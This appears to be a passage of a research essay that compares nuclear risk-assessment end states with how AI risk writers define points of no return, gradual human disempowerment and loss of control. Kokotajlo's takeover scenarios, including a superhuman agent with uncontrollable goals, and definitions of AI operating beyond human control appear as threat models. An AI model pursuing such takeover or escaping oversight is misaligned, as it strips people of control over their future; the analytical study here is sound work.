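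In the TMI-2 accident, at least 45% of the core melted and nearly 19 tonnes of it ended up at the bottom of the vessel, but the vessel held. The history alone cannot prove which action saved it, because nobody can rerun the accident without the late cooling. Still, operators had refilled the vessel less than 20 minutes before the molten material fell, and well after the core had met the usual criterion for damage. How close the vessel came to failing remained a research question for years, and the NRC's *Calculations to Estimate the Margin to Failure in the TMI-2 Vessel* appeared only in 1994.

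The operators also did not know which state the core was in. Rempe and colleagues write that many people believed or hoped the damage was minor until a camera lowered into the vessel three years later showed a large empty space where the upper core had been. An analyst with a simulation can see the cladding temperature at every moment, but the people who have to act may not know it.

Siu and colleagues criticize risk models that treat a threshold as "game over". Assuming that every flood above a certain height destroys the core makes higher flood walls look too valuable compared with better warnings, watertight doors or plans for restoring equipment. Likewise, analysts who stop at core damage may overestimate the harm to the public when operators could easily limit the release. Level 2 analysis continues past core damage. ASME and ANS, which also publish the Level 1 standard, cover it in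 a separate standard, *Severe Accident Progression and Radiological Release (Level 2) PRA Standard* (2024).

Late action can also do harm. Tyrväinen and colleagues note that restoring emergency cooling during a critical period may produce large amounts of hydrogen, which can explode. They suggest that analysts may need to model several recovery times instead of a single success-or-failure branch.

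Finland's nuclear regulator has a separate definition of success for a core that is already damaged. In a "controlled state following a severe reactor accident", heat removal from the debris and the containment is secure, and the debris is at a steady or falling temperature. The debris also cannot restart a chain reaction and no longer releases significant amounts of radioactive material. A "safe state" also requires the pressure in the containment to be low enough that little would leak out even through a hole.

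### What counts as a safe ending?

PRA analysts use the end state "safe and stable" for sequences that avoid core damage. The American industry standard defines it as a condition in which the reactor's cooling system is "controllable at or near desired values". The NRC glossary defines it as a condition in which the reactor achieves the necessary safety functions. The Finnish regulator requires the reactor to be shut down and no longer under pressure, with secure removal of its remaining heat.

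The International Atomic Energy Agency adds that the safety functions must work throughout the mission time, and that analysts must not expect the plant to lose them soon afterwards. Analysts need compelling evidence that the equipment could keep working indefinitely, or high confidence that something else could take over.

Tyrväinen and colleagues searched for numerical criteria for a safe, stable state and found only one, a limit on how close the reactor may be to a chain reaction. The literature offers many measurable surrogates for core damage, including the thirteen that the *Compendium* compares, but almost none for safety. Tyrväinen and colleagues observe that in practice analysts often treat a plant as safe if its core is not damaged within a fixed period, typically 24 hours, without establishing that the plant has reached a stable state.

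Analysts often adopt the 24-hour period from earlier practice without examining it in detail. The NRC handbook for assessing events at operating plants still gives the PRA mission time as 24 hours. Some analyses use other periods for particular equipment. After a pipe break, low-pressure injection may need to work for only one hour before another mode of cooling takes over for the remaining 23. In some studies, emergency generators must run for 72 hours.

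NRC staff simulated blackouts at the Duane Arnold plant in which a steam-driven pump took water from an outside storage tank. Every run that used the tank looked safe and stable at hour 24, so the staff extended the runs to 48 hours. In the run with the least water in the tank and a large leak from the pump seals, the tank ran out at hour 24.1. The steam-driven pump then had to draw nearly boiling water from a pool inside the containment, and bubbles in that water would probably damage it. With a fuller tank and the normal seal leak, the water lasted beyond hour 48.

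In another accident at the same plant, a portable pump failed at exactly hour 24. A smaller pump kept injecting water, but the level slowly fell and reached the top of the fuel at hour 40. It settled at two-thirds of the fuel's height, which still provided enough cooling to prevent damage. At about hour 62, the water tank fell to its reserve level and the smaller pump shut off automatically. Core damage followed at about hour 64. A 24-hour analysis would have counted this sequence as a success. Operators could have used the 38 hours between the portable pump's failure and the smaller pump's shutoff to arrange more water.

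Even a run that avoids core damage may not count as a success. In runs where the storage tank was unavailable from the start, the simulated steam-driven pump drew from the hot pool for more than 16 hours and the core stayed cool. The staff did not accept these runs as safe and stable, because a real pump would probably have failed. When they made the pump fail as soon as conditions became unsuitable, at hour 5.3, core damage occurred at hour 9.4.

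Another problem arises when the core is cool but the containment has failed. NRC staff say that whether this is an acceptable Level 1 end state is partly a philosophical question. The plant has lost one of its main barriers, although the failure may relieve the pressure that was preventing pumps from working. Because the core is still cooled, analysts do not expect a large release within the mission time. A model that records only core damage would put this plant in the same category as one with every barrier intact.

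### Sequences that are neither damaged nor stable

The industry standard does not allow analysts using its more demanding grades simply to count a sequence as safe because 24 hours have passed. If the plant is not stable by then, they must evaluate the sequence further. NRC staff list three acceptable approaches:

- Assign the sequence to a suitable plant damage state, which treats it as a failure and passes it to the Level 2 analysis.
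- Extend the mission time until the plant reaches an acceptable end state.
- Add further repairs or operator actions to the model that could bring the plant to a stable state.

Assigning a damage state is cautious and needs no further simulation, but it can overstate the core damage frequency by counting accidents that people would have stopped. Extending the run lets analysts calculate the outcome instead of assuming it, provided the simulation is still reliable over the longer period. Adding recovery actions can make the model more realistic and will usually lower the calculated risk, so analysts need evidence that people could carry them out.

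That evidence is harder to obtain for long accidents. PRA analysts distinguish recovery, such as using other equipment or opening a valve by hand, from repair, which means fixing the failed part. They usually leave out repairs because core damage would come first, spare parts may not be available, and procedures direct operators to other equipment. Over several days, repairs become plausible and the model has to include them. In their review of Fukushima, Siu and colleagues list other issues that long accidents raise, including supplies from outside the plant, further shocks, exhausted operators and the meaning of "safe and stable".

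Tyrväinen and colleagues report a practical rule that Ma and Buell proposed in 2016. Analysts should check whether temperatures and other important quantities are steady when a simulation ends. If so, analysts can treat the plant as safe and stable. If not, they should run the simulation longer, to 72 hours where practical. Ma and Buell advise against going further because the calculations become less accurate and because, by then, people will probably have intervened to end the accident in ways the model does not include.

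The trend test would flag the invented index from the first section, which stood at 71 in year 50 and was still falling. The argument for stopping at 72 hours applies less well to gradual disempowerment because it depends on help becoming more likely as time passes. That is reasonable to expect for a damaged plant in a functioning country. But in the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people gradually lose the economic and political influence they would need to reverse the decline, so a longer wait could make recovery less likely.

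## What do writers on AI mean by a point of no return?

If people lose the means of recovery as a decline goes on, there may be a last moment when they can still change the outcome. Writers on AI have called this moment a point of no return, a critical threshold and a reversibility threshold. They use these terms for different people losing different abilities, and in some cases people could still undo the loss if they were willing to give up enough.

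### The last chance to act

In his 2020 post *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Daniel Kokotajlo defined the point of no return as "the day we AI risk reducers lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk". An AI takeover, in the usual sense, means that AI systems are firmly in political control of the world. Kokotajlo argued that the date of takeover is the wrong one to forecast, because preventing a takeover may become impossible years before it happens.

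Kokotajlo had career planning in mind. Suppose someone expects a takeover in 20 years and starts on a career that will pay off in 15. If the last chance to prevent the takeover comes in year 10, the plan fails even though the forecast was correct. He thought the last chance might also come years before two common milestones in AI forecasting: a doubling of world output within four years, and the deployment of superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at all kinds of mental work.

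He gave three examples. In the first, a developer has built a superhuman AI agent and still keeps it contained, but nobody knows how to make such a system pursue the goals its makers intend. Competitors will soon release their own versions, and there is too little time to convince them of the danger. The AI might need years to take over, but people could oppose it only with another AI that has the same fault.

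In the second example, many weaker and more specialized systems spread through the economy. Their abilities improve faster than safety methods, and they make so much money that political opposition blocks attempts to slow them down or keep them out of positions of power. In the third, AI is not very capable except at persuasion, but propaganda has made public debate so tribal that nobody can get governments or AI projects to take the risk seriously.

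The second example is the closest to gradual disempowerment. In all three, Kokotajlo considers it too late even though AI systems do not yet control the world. In the Byron shutdown accident, a plant with only the closed-loop pump was in a similar position once the relief valve had stuck.

Kokotajlo credited the philosopher Toby Ord with the same idea. Ord had said that people concerned with existential risk should focus on the time when they can still act, which may come well before the catastrophe. His example was climate change, whose effects arrive long after the actions that cause them.

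The word "we" in Kokotajlo's definition causes a problem for risk models. As a variant of the third example, he suggested that the community of people working on AI risk might break up or become worse at seeking the truth. Under his definition, this could be a point of no return even if governments and the public kept all their influence. The definition makes sense for a group planning its own work, but a model of human influence over society should not count one community's break-up as a failure of the whole system.

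### Can the point have a date?

Kokotajlo acknowledged that people might lose influence gradually over several years rather than in a single day, and that this process might already have begun. In a comment below *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, one reader objected that he had treated this possibility as an afterthought when it was the underlying reality. The reader expected influence to depend on so many causes that no single event could mark its loss, so a dated point of no return could at best be an approximation. In the reader's view, people lost some influence when OpenAI was founded, for example, and some in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not drop everything else to work on the problem.

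The same reader also argued that a point of no return exists only relative to a set of possible actions, and illustrated this with a falling ball. Suppose the ball weighs one kilogram and someone can stop it only with a net, which breaks above a certain momentum. The ball gains 9.8 units of momentum (kilogram metres per second) every second. If the net can withstand 19.6 units, the last moment to catch the ball is two seconds after its release. If it can withstand 49 units, the last moment is at five seconds. The deadline depends on the net as well as the ball, just as the deadline at Byron depended on which pump the operators could use.

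Kokotajlo agreed that the point depends on who is acting and said his definition showed this by referring to a "we". He also clarified that he measured the loss from the influence the group has now, so even if it had far more five years ago, the point of no return comes when most of what remains is gone. He offered to describe treating the point as a date as a simplified model if he revised the post.

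If influence declines at a constant percentage rate, measuring the loss from the present means that the point of no return never gets any closer. Suppose influence halves every ten years and counts as mostly gone once 90% has disappeared. Measured from today, that takes 33 years. Someone who measures ten years from now, starting from the smaller amount left, will also get 33 years. A modeller can avoid this problem by fixing the baseline year in advance.

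Another commenter raised the opposite problem. If the possible actions include everything a person could physically do, there is hardly any point of no return, because somebody could always type out the code of a safe and powerful AI. The definition therefore needs a list of actions that people might realistically take. This commenter still defended Kokotajlo's main point, that people who assume their influence will last until the takeover will make bad plans. That argument holds as long as influence declines well before the takeover, whether suddenly or gradually.

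### Why the loss might be irreversible

Kokotajlo's examples explain why a particular group might run out of time. Kulveit and colleagues claim more broadly that humanity's loss of influence over the economy, culture and the state could become "effectively irreversible". They argue that even governments that seized property, revoked rights or committed genocide needed people to run them. This left people some influence, and systems that failed to support basic human needs eventually collapsed. If AI systems do the work instead, a society could go on functioning without meeting those needs.

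Replacing people with AI also weakens the tools they would use to reverse their loss of influence. Workers can strike and consumers can boycott because companies need their labour and money. Once companies can use AI systems instead of workers, a strike does them little harm, and people without wages have less spending to withhold. Skills may disappear even earlier. When firms and individuals expect AI to take over a task, they have less reason to train people for it, which makes the switch to AI more likely and harder to undo.

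Governments depend on citizens for taxes, and on soldiers and police officers who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare the future they fear with existing "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and have less need to answer to the public. A government with automated security forces would not have to worry about soldiers or police disobeying. It might also predict and stop protests before they put pressure on it, which would remove revolution as a last resort.

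In culture, societies slowly learn to resist harmful ideas and products, as they have begun to do with spam and social media addiction. AI could produce new and more persuasive ones faster than people learn to recognize them. That would make it harder for people to notice what they are losing and agree on a response.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using a healthy part of society to repair a damaged one can shift the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, citizens can again buy what they need, but they now depend on the state for money, and the state no longer depends on them for taxes. Giving the state power to protect culture from AI would also let it influence what citizens believe. If citizens had more direct power over the state, it would be more vulnerable to whatever is distorting public opinion.

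Competition is a further obstacle, because a company or country that keeps people in charge may fall behind those that do not. If only some countries limit AI, the most powerful economies could become those whose people have the least influence. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits on AI to work mostly as stopgaps, although they believe people can still intervene successfully today.

These feedbacks are reasons to expect that reversal will become harder, but whether it becomes impossible depends largely on how strong they are. Suppose each loss of influence causes a further loss half as large. An initial loss of 10 points then levels off at a total of 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 20 points. If each loss instead causes another at least as large, the decline continues until no influence remains. Kulveit and colleagues describe how losses spread from one system to another but do not estimate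 how large the effects are, so their argument does not establish which case applies.

### Prosperous but without influence

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment, and each takes a different form in the economy, culture and the state.

| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labour's share of output falls towards zero, but people may live well on investments or state payments | AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities |
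| Culture | Human culture flourishes but becomes marginal, while AI systems produce and select most of what people see | People cannot understand the culture around them, or it manipulates them against their interests |
| State | Elections continue, but politicians rely on AI systems to advise on, draft and carry out the law | Citizens cannot understand the law, and the state treats human involvement as a source of error or a security risk |

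For the cultural case, Kulveit and colleagues point to Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped many Indigenous artists produce and share more work, yet their cultures have little influence within the states where they live.

The distinction concerns how badly people fare, not whether they can recover. People in a relatively disempowered society might still be able to change its laws and take back decisions, or they might have lost that ability without noticing because incomes are rising and services work well. Kulveit and colleagues count a government that can stop any challenge in advance as a form of relative disempowerment, in which life may be safe and comfortable. On their account, people could lose the last chance to reverse the process long before anyone goes hungry.

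### Thresholds in a spiral

*Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a more general form of this pattern, the disempowerment spiral, which is a feedback loop in which a threat weakens someone's ability to respond to it. For example, HIV destroys the immune system that fights it. Similarly, a criminal organization can take over a city by intimidating witnesses and bribing the police until nobody can stop it.

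The essay divides the ability to respond into three parts: reasoning capacity (recognizing the problem and working out what would help), implementation capacity (acting on those conclusions) and, for groups, coordination capacity (working together). A spiral can weaken any of these. Depression can make it harder to see what help is available, bombing can destroy the factories a country needs for its defence, and political polarization can prevent people who see the problem from acting together.

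At some stage the victim passes a critical threshold, beyond which it can no longer control the threat without outside help. According to the essay, this typically happens well before the victim has lost all its power. People may still have a lot of power then, but less than they now need to contain the threat.

Suppose a society has 100 units of capacity to respond to a threat and loses 3 a year. Containing the threat takes 20 units at first, and the requirement grows by 5 a year. Capacity and requirement are equal when 100 − 3t = 20 + 5t, which gives t = 10 years. After that, the society can no longer contain the threat, although it still has 70 units at the crossing and will not run out for another 23 years. A threshold on capacity alone would miss this crossing, because 70 units would be enough against a weaker threat. A model would need to track both the capacity people have and the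 capacity they need.

A single spiral may also have several thresholds. In a pandemic, one threshold is the point after which nobody can limit the spread among the general population. Others come when the disease permanently sets back economic development, when society loses key institutions, and when humanity dies out. Anyone who says a society has "passed the threshold" therefore has to specify which one.

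The exception for outside help would not apply if gradual disempowerment affected every country at once. A person in a cult may have friends outside it, and a country that has lost control of its institutions may have allies, but in a global decline nobody would be left outside to help. The essay relies on analogies and acknowledges that it has no tight argument that most existential risks work this way. It also says that observers will not usually be able to pinpoint when a critical threshold was crossed.

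### When rebuilding costs too much

In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) describes the threshold in economic terms. Sahoo imagines governments that use AGI systems to allocate resources. These systems favour problems that attract attention, so money and expert staff go to visible crises instead of long-term prevention. Officials delegate more decisions because human deliberation looks slow, and they gradually lose the skill and standing to challenge the systems' recommendations.

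Sahoo defines the reversibility threshold as the point beyond which normal institutional processes cannot restore this human capacity. People could still rebuild it in principle, but they would need large investments over many years. Each institution would get more immediate benefit from spending the money on AGI systems or the latest crisis, so Sahoo concludes that institutions acting rationally would not fund the rebuilding.

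The model behind this argument represents human capacity to contest and change AGI recommendations by C and the share of decisions made without human deliberation by D. Each year,

C(next year) = C(this year) × (1 − δD − α, if the capacity goes unused).

Drawing on studies of outsourcing and skill loss, Sahoo sets δ, the annual loss of capacity from delegation, at 8% and α, the annual loss from disuse, at 9%. The α term drops out if people use the capacity. If institutions delegate everything and never use human judgement, capacity falls by 17% a year, leaving about 6% after 15 years and 2% after 20. Falling capacity also leads to more delegation, which completes the feedback loop.

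With these values, Sahoo reports that capacity reaches the reversibility threshold after 15 to 20 years. The result depends heavily on the two rates.

| Scenario | Loss from delegation (δ) | Loss from disuse (α) | Years to the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 3% | 2% | 40–50 |
| Baseline | 8% | 9% | 15–20 |
| Fast | 15% | 15% | 8–12 |

Combining formal channels for challenging AI decisions with guaranteed attention to high-impact problems delays the threshold to about year 25 in one set of results. Separate, protected funding for long-term institutions delays it to about year 38.

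The equation cannot show that a threshold exists. Capacity stays level if institutions delegate nothing and keep using human judgement, and otherwise it falls. No term allows it to grow, so any decline is irreversible, and nothing changes when C crosses the threshold. Sahoo also reports that capacity begins to recover under a full package of reforms, so the simulations must include something missing from the printed equation. The case for a threshold rests on the separate argument about what institutions would be willing to pay.

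Sahoo cites the US federal budget as evidence. By Sahoo's classification, inflation-adjusted spending on prevention and long-term capacity fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and did not recover when the economy did. (Sahoo describes these sums as about 86% and 52% of all federal spending, which cannot be right, since the total runs to trillions of dollars.) The figures are consistent with the theory, but they show only that the government did not restore the spending, not that it had become unable to or that the price of doing so had become too high.

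The amount an institution is willing to pay can also change. An election, a disaster or a new law might make a government willing to fund something it had refused for decades. Sahoo's own proposals include constitutional protection for prevention budgets, which would work by changing institutions' incentives to pay. Sahoo accepts that the threshold moves as AGI capabilities grow and delegation deepens, and leaves its location for real institutions as an open research question.

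### Would people let it happen?

Petr Jedlička, in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that the decline would be so smooth. Jedlička mainly objects that Kulveit and colleagues, and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh in a similar account, describe only feedbacks that make the situation worse. Real societies also produce feedback in the other direction. When people believe that a technology threatens their livelihood or freedom, they organize against it, and their opposition can change how others use it.

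Jedlička's historical examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm workers destroyed threshing machines. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička expects opposition to AI to be stronger in one respect than earlier movements, because many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled and may be better able to organize.

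Countries may also take different paths. The European Union has stronger traditions of market regulation and social insurance than the United States, and the Chinese government has tighter control over companies and public debate. Jedlička therefore expects some paths to branch or reverse, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a "global and permanent" loss. People who expect a technological breakthrough might even start a social upheaval before it arrives, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity", and the upheaval might then delay or prevent the breakthrough.

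Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They ask whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it, and reply that corporate influence over law and public opinion would make this hard. They also discuss whether the economy, culture and the state could keep one another in check, so it is not quite fair to say they consider only harmful feedback. But they explain why resistance might fail without showing that it probably would.

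The disagreement is largely about timing. A strike works while an employer still needs the strikers. If people organize while they have that leverage, they may win rules that preserve it. If they wait until AI systems can do their jobs and police their protests, they may achieve little. The Luddite and Swing revolts do not settle the question, because Jedlička accepts that their direct effects were often short-lived, and because the economy then still depended on human workers.

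Jedlička accepts that some paths may still end in disempowerment, and that a failed uprising could strengthen those in power for decades or permanently. Events could also follow the gradual scenario for a long time before a sudden revolt interrupted it. A modeller who had already classified that history as a failure and stopped the simulation would miss the reversal.

### Comparing the definitions

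Sienicki and Sienicki's endpoint requires both lost influence and no realistic way to restore it. They add that delegation alone is not permanent disempowerment. People may hand over many decisions and still keep the right to overrule the AI systems, the option to replace them, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The table compares their definition with the others.

| Source | Who loses the ability? | Ability to do what? | Is return impossible or too costly? |
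|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | People working to reduce AI risk | Reduce the risk significantly | Neither strictly: some influence may remain, but too little to matter |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Humanity | Command resources and influence outcomes | "Effectively" irreversible, because the means of reversal weaken and competition punishes those who try |
| *Disempowerment spirals* | Whoever faces the threat | Bring the threat under control | Impossible without outside help |
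| Sahoo | Human institutions | Contest and change AGI recommendations | Too costly for institutions to choose |
| Sienicki and Sienicki | Humanity | Influence civilization's long-term course and restore that influence | No realistic means remain |

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that humanity has no central authority, explicit objectives or deliberately designed means of control. The paper defines humanity's control as a collective capacity to set and reset goals, which people may lose through many local decisions to delegate, each of them reasonable. But any attempt to reverse the loss would have to come from particular governments, companies or movements, so a model of whether humanity can recover has to specify which of them might act and what they could do.

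The definitions also differ in that Kokotajlo's concerns the ability to prevent a loss, while those of Sahoo and the Sienickis concern the ability to repair it. At Three Mile Island, operators missed the chance to prevent core damage but still cooled the debris and kept it inside the vessel. Similarly, people might fail to prevent a loss of influence and later regain some of it.

All of these definitions allow for recoveries that are physically possible but unlikely or expensive, because they use words such as "significantly", "effectively" and "realistic". To use any of the definitions in a model, a modeller would have to replace such words with a probability or a price.

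### Failure or last chance?

Kokotajlo's point of no return is the time of the last opportunity to avoid a bad outcome, rather than the outcome itself, so it could not serve as a model's failure set. A modeller has to define the takeover first and then work out when the available actions stop preventing it. The critical threshold in a disempowerment spiral has the same role, although comparing capacity with need suggests what to measure.

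Relative and absolute disempowerment both describe outcomes, and either could serve as a failure set once someone had chosen measurable limits. Absolute disempowerment would be easier to recognize because it involves unmet needs and lost freedoms. But neither definition requires the condition to be permanent, so a society that recovered after ten years of severe deprivation would enter the failure set along with one that never recovered. The endpoint that Sienicki and Sienicki propose excludes the society that recovered, but it requires the modeller to judge what could happen after every simulated loss of influence.

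Sahoo's threshold is the easiest to simulate, because the program only has to check whether C has fallen below a fixed value. Crossing it could count as failure in a model of whether people can challenge AI decisions, since low capacity is itself the harm there. In a model of what happens to people afterwards, the crossing marks only the last time that institutions would choose to pay for recovery. Either way, the modeller would need evidence for the chosen value.

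The choice affects which histories count as failures. In the invented spiral above, the society can no longer contain the threat after year 10, but its capacity does not fall to 10 units until year 30. If the simulation stops at year 20, the history counts as safe when failure means having 10 units or fewer, but as a failure from year 10 when failure means being unable to contain the threat. The second rule includes declines that would reach 10 units only after the simulation ends, but it also counts as lost any society that an unexpected revolt or change of government would have rescued in year 25.

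## What end states do AI risk models use now, and what could be measured?

Researchers who model AI risks mostly end their sequences at a damaging event or an amount of damage. Either end state works for a cyberattack, but a society could lose its influence over decades without any single damaging event, even while its income rose.

### Where "PRA for AI" stops

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework, PRA for AI, that borrows from nuclear and aerospace practice to estimate the risk from one AI system. Assessors start from a feature of the system, such as its reasoning ability or internet access, and write scenarios describing the steps by which that feature could lead to harm. They judge how severe and how likely the harm would be in each scenario, and a spreadsheet converts the two judgements into a risk level from 0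 to 9.

Every pathway ends in a "terminal aspect", the part of the world where the harm occurs. The list of terminal aspects includes individual autonomy, people's economic opportunities, and collective autonomy and governance, so an assessor can find a place in it for gradual disempowerment. But a terminal aspect doesn't specify what condition that part of the world is in, just as recording that a reactor accident ended "in the core" wouldn't specify whether the core was damaged. A separate scale of six severity levels describes the condition, with minimum values for several kinds of harm.

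| Severity level | Deaths | Damage | People unemployed for a year or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | 300 |
| 2. Tragic | 20 | $200 million | 6,000 |
| 3. Severe | 700 | $7 billion | 200,000 |
| 4. Devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion | 12 million |
| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | 15,000 |
| 6. Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | Most humans cannot earn enough to live |

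The boundaries between levels come from multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers: 21, then 21 × 34 = 714, then 714 × 55 = 39,270, and so on. Wisakanto and colleagues chose a steep progression because harm from AI can cascade through society. They then converted deaths into other kinds of harm. In the lower levels, one death is equivalent to about $10 million in damage or 300 long-term unemployed people. Two entries break this pattern and are probably misprints. The damage at level 4 should be about $400 billion, and the unemployment at level 5 about a billion people.

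The full scale also covers geopolitical effects, economic and environmental damage, and social disruption, but it has no row for irreversibility. Two harms of the same size therefore get the same level even if society recovers from one in five years and never recovers from the other. Level 6 of economic damage includes "near-total value capture by AI", which comes close to relative disempowerment, in which people may live well without influence. A country where AI systems earned almost all the income and everyone received a generous allowance might qualify, but the scale gives no threshold for "near-total".

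Wisakanto and colleagues give examples to help assessors choose a level. They put "knowledge collapse" and over-dependency on an AI system, in a group of notable size, at level 2, the same level as a plane crash. A system that manages to "robustly disempower humanity" is at level 6. If the first is an early stage of the second, an assessor who rates it only by its present size will miss most of the danger. A level 2 harm scores at most 5 out of 9, however likely it is, while disempowerment of humanity scores 8 even if its probability is only 1 in 5,000.

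The framework does have terms for slow processes. "Accumulation" means small harms that add up to a major one, and "entrainment" covers the habits, economic roles and social pressures that keep people using a system. An assessor could use these terms to connect over-dependency with disempowerment. But the framework describes them in words, without equations, and the protocol that Wisakanto and colleagues recommend for standard assessments leaves them out.

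Assessors also have to choose a period for the probabilities, and the examples given are one year and five years. A slow decline could easily take more than five years to reach level 6. Each assessment also covers only one AI system or product line, whereas people might lose influence to thousands of systems that would each look harmless alone. Wisakanto and colleagues list correlated failures across several systems as a subject for future research.

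### Three steps for a process without an event

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, models gradual loss of control directly and reduces it to three elements:

- Hazard: AI systems with general capabilities.
- Event: AI displaces human labour.
- Consequence: humans lose autonomy.

In a somewhat more detailed flowchart, based on the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, capable AI spreads through the economy, people lose their jobs, and they can no longer afford basic necessities. This end state is the economic form of absolute disempowerment. The flowchart leaves out culture, the state, and the case in which people keep a comfortable income but lose their influence.

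Chin describes the risk as non-linear, with no single defining event, but the model's format requires one. "AI displaces human labour" could take decades. To identify when a simulated history first enters this condition, a modeller would have to decide how much labour AI must displace, and then how much autonomy people must lose. The model also has no step for recovery. Chin reviews earlier schemes that classify harms by reversibility, but does not include it among the paper's seven dimensions.

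Chin uses the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 as a historical comparison. Interacting trading algorithms helped to wipe almost $1 trillion off American share values that day. The algorithms had spread through the market over years and the crash took minutes, which shows that people can build up a weakness slowly before suddenly discovering it. The crash is a much weaker example of lasting loss, because prices rebounded within half an hour. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a decline that can happen without a crash.

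Chin does not assign probabilities or severities, so the model can suggest where to intervene but cannot produce a risk estimate.

### Why quantitative models leave out slow risks

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, draw on a workshop of 22 experts. They want models that give the probability of exceeding a harm threshold within a set period, P(τ ≤ T) from the first section. The paper covers AI-assisted cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and parts of loss of control. It excludes labour displacement, though some of its questions about method may also apply there.

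Most current AI risk models are snapshots in which an attacker follows a likely path against a fixed defence. Modellers could instead give each variable a separate value for every period, add feedback between attack and defence, or simulate many people and organizations reacting to one another. These approaches are feasible but need many more parameters.

The number of parameter pairs that might be correlated grows even faster, from 10 with five parameters to 45 with ten. According to Jackson and colleagues, most modellers assume that the parameters are independent, which is rarely justified. In a model of gradual disempowerment, that assumption would remove the main claim, that losses in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another. A standard Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show how the probability of one thing depends on another, also cannot represent this feedback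 without an extension, because its arrows cannot form a loop.

Nobody can check these models against the catastrophes they describe, because none has happened. Jackson and colleagues add that loss of control has no historical analogues from which to build a full set of scenarios. They propose testing individual steps by experiment and checking whether a model's conclusions hold when its uncertain inputs change. An experimenter could test in an afternoon whether AI helps a novice hacker. It would take much longer to test a comparable step in gradual disempowerment, such as governments listening less to citizens whose taxes they no longer need.

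Legal thresholds don't cover gradual disempowerment either. California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risks, which Jackson and colleagues summarize as contributions to events with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. People could lose most of their influence without any such event.

### How much loss of control counts?

Policy documents usually use the term "loss of control" instead of "disempowerment". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) lists assessing this risk as a separate research area, but experts do not agree on a definition. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, an Apollo Research report, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found definitions that differ on how capable the AI must be and whether people can regain control. Their examples include the 2025 Singapore Consensus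 and a RAND report on emergency preparedness.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues) is the most widely supported document on the subject. It appeared in February 2026 with contributions from over 100 experts. The table states the report's position as summarized by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Stix and colleagues proposed the three degrees of loss of control.

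| Source | What counts | Must the loss be permanent? |
|---|---|---|
| RAND | Human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with potentially catastrophic results | No |
| Singapore Consensus, 2025 | Advanced AI operates outside human control | Nearly: there is "no clear path to regaining control" |
| Bengio and colleagues | At least one AI system operates beyond anyone's control | Not always: regaining control may be expensive or impossible |
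| Stix and colleagues, "deviation" | Some harm or inconvenience, too little to count as a national-level event in the United States | No, and containment is fairly easy |
| Stix and colleagues, "bounded" | Great damage or suffering | No, but containment is difficult and may be costly |
| Stix and colleagues, "strict" | The most severe harm possible, such as human extinction | Yes |
| *Reframing AI Loss of Control* | People cannot set attainable goals and reliably achieve them | No, and the loss comes in degrees |

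All but the last of these sources are mainly about AI systems that escape human control. Gradual disempowerment could happen even if every system does what its owner asks. The international report covers threats to human autonomy and effects on the job market under a different heading, systemic risks, according to the news article *AI Safety Report 2026* (heise online). Stix and colleagues exclude human disempowerment from their study because of its "uncertain nature".

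The scheme used by Stix and colleagues would have trouble accommodating a rich society that had permanently lost its influence. They rank events by severity, meaning how many people suffer and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. In principle, such a society would score low on material harm and very high on persistence. But when they plotted 12 scenarios from the literature, they used economic impact as a proxy for both. A permanent harm with little economic impact cannot stand out on such a graph, and none of the three degrees describes it.

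The same report's concept of a vulnerable society may be more useful to modellers. Stix and colleagues call a society vulnerable when AI systems have, or could obtain, enough resources, permissions and abilities to cause loss of control once something triggers it. They expect society to reach this state eventually unless it manages the pressures to give AI more access. A modeller could record entry into this state separately from loss of control, much as a reactor analyst can record that the water has fallen below the top of the fuel before the core is damaged.

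*Reframing AI Loss of Control* fits gradual disempowerment better because it defines control by what people can achieve rather than what they can make an AI do. Control requires the ability to set and revise goals, a working loop of observing, deciding and acting, enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and organizations whose goals do not conflict too much. People can lose any of these without an AI gaining control. They can also lose control at one level and keep it at another, as when a city can no longer run its own traffic system but can still replace the company that does.

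This definition needs a cut-off before anyone can use it in a simulation. The paper holds that people could lose some control to AI far less capable than a superintelligence, and that the potential for this has long existed. If any loss counted as failure, a model might record failure in its first year.

### Labour's share of income

Labour's share of national income is easy to measure, and in 2025 Kulveit and colleagues put it at about 60% in the United States. The international report considers how AI may affect workers' income relative to that of capital owners. Computer Weekly compares the report's view with a 2024 assessment by the International Monetary Fund, which found that AI would probably worsen inequality. Both the report and the assessment describe expected effects rather than a measured decline.

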